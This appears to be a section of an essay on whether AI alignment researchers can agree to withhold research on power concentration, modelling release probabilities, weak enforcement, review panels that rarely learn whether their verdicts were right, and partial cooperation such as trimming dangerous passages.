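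AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued about who should write rules for withholding research. One view is that everyone whose work the rules would affect has to take part, because people become defensive when outsiders tell them what to withhold. A researcher who disagreed wanted guidelines only for alignment researchers. This researcher wanted to withhold some results from the wider AI community and did not expect that community to accept the guidelines.

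A small group can write rules for itself, but the five outsiders who keep the chance of release at 58% are unlikely to follow rules they did not help write. A norm for power-concentration analyses would therefore need the support of political scientists, lawyers, journalists and AI company staff as well as the few dozen specialists. They could debate it using invented cases, so nobody would have to reveal a real finding.

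### Broken agreements and missing feedback

Even authors who join may break their word. Suppose all 20 join, but each author who still likes the paper after a refusal has a 10% chance of publishing it anyway. The chance of release then rises from 1.3% to 28%.

The field could do little to punish a researcher who published an analysis that others thought should be withheld. Colleagues might stop sharing drafts with the researcher, or a funder might refuse the next grant, but neither would matter much to someone with another job and a large audience. Public criticism would draw attention to the paper. Harsher penalties would be worse, because whoever controlled them could use them against people who publish justified warnings.

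Preprint servers have difficulty enforcing even simple rules. Researchers estimated that papers posted on four servers in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 references to works that did not exist. arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit papers containing AI-generated errors they failed to check. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson praises the aim but doubts that bans can work on this scale. A rule against papers that would help someone seize power would be much harder to enforce, because informed people may disagree for years about whether a paper would do so, while anyone can check whether a reference exists.

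Armstrong's analysis of the curse implies that well-meaning authors need confidence in one another more than they need punishments. A panel can earn some of that confidence by hearing authors out and offering a version of the paper it would approve. An author who can publish most of a paper has less reason to break the agreement over the rest.

A review panel can't easily find out whether its verdicts are right. If it withholds a paper, nobody sees what publication would have done. If it approves one, the harm may be too rare to notice. Suppose that 20 approved papers each added one chance in 1,000 of a successful coup. The chance that no coup followed would still be 98%, and the panel could easily conclude that it had been too strict.

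A small field would learn slowly even with perfect hindsight. A panel that approves 9.8% of harmful papers instead of 1.3%, because its members' errors overlap, would still have a 36% chance of making no mistakes on ten such papers. If the field produces only a handful of difficult papers a year, the panel could take several years to judge ten harmful ones.

A panel can learn faster from questions whose answers it can check. Its members could predict how likely someone else is to publish the same idea within a year, or how soon an institution will close a gap, and later check their predictions. They could also review a mix of harmless findings and old findings about gaps that have since closed, to test whether they can identify what would have been new to a hostile reader. These exercises would test the guesses on which the panel's verdicts depend, though they would not measure the chance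 of a coup.

### What partial cooperation can still achieve

Lowering the chance of release from 97% to 58% reduces the paper's expected harm by about 40%. The panel is well worth having if it is cheap to run and rarely blocks good papers.

Having fewer willing authors also delays release. Suppose that an author who misjudges the harmful paper takes two years on average to have the idea and publish it, with the same chance in every month, and that the panel decides at once. With 20 independent authors, the paper has a 72% chance of coming out within a year. If 15 of them follow the panel and five don't, the chance falls to 28%. An institution that needs a year to close a gap would then usually have enough time, but only if somebody tells it about the gap, so the panel should delay only the method and release the warning at once.

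A newcomer who would never accept a refusal may still agree to describe a weakness in general terms or leave out one paragraph. If half of the outsiders who would have published the harmful paper agreed to remove the dangerous passage, the chance of it appearing would fall from 58% to 35%. Reviewers could suggest such edits to anyone, without asking them to join or promise anything. But the suggestions have to reach authors before they post, since readers may copy the original within minutes.
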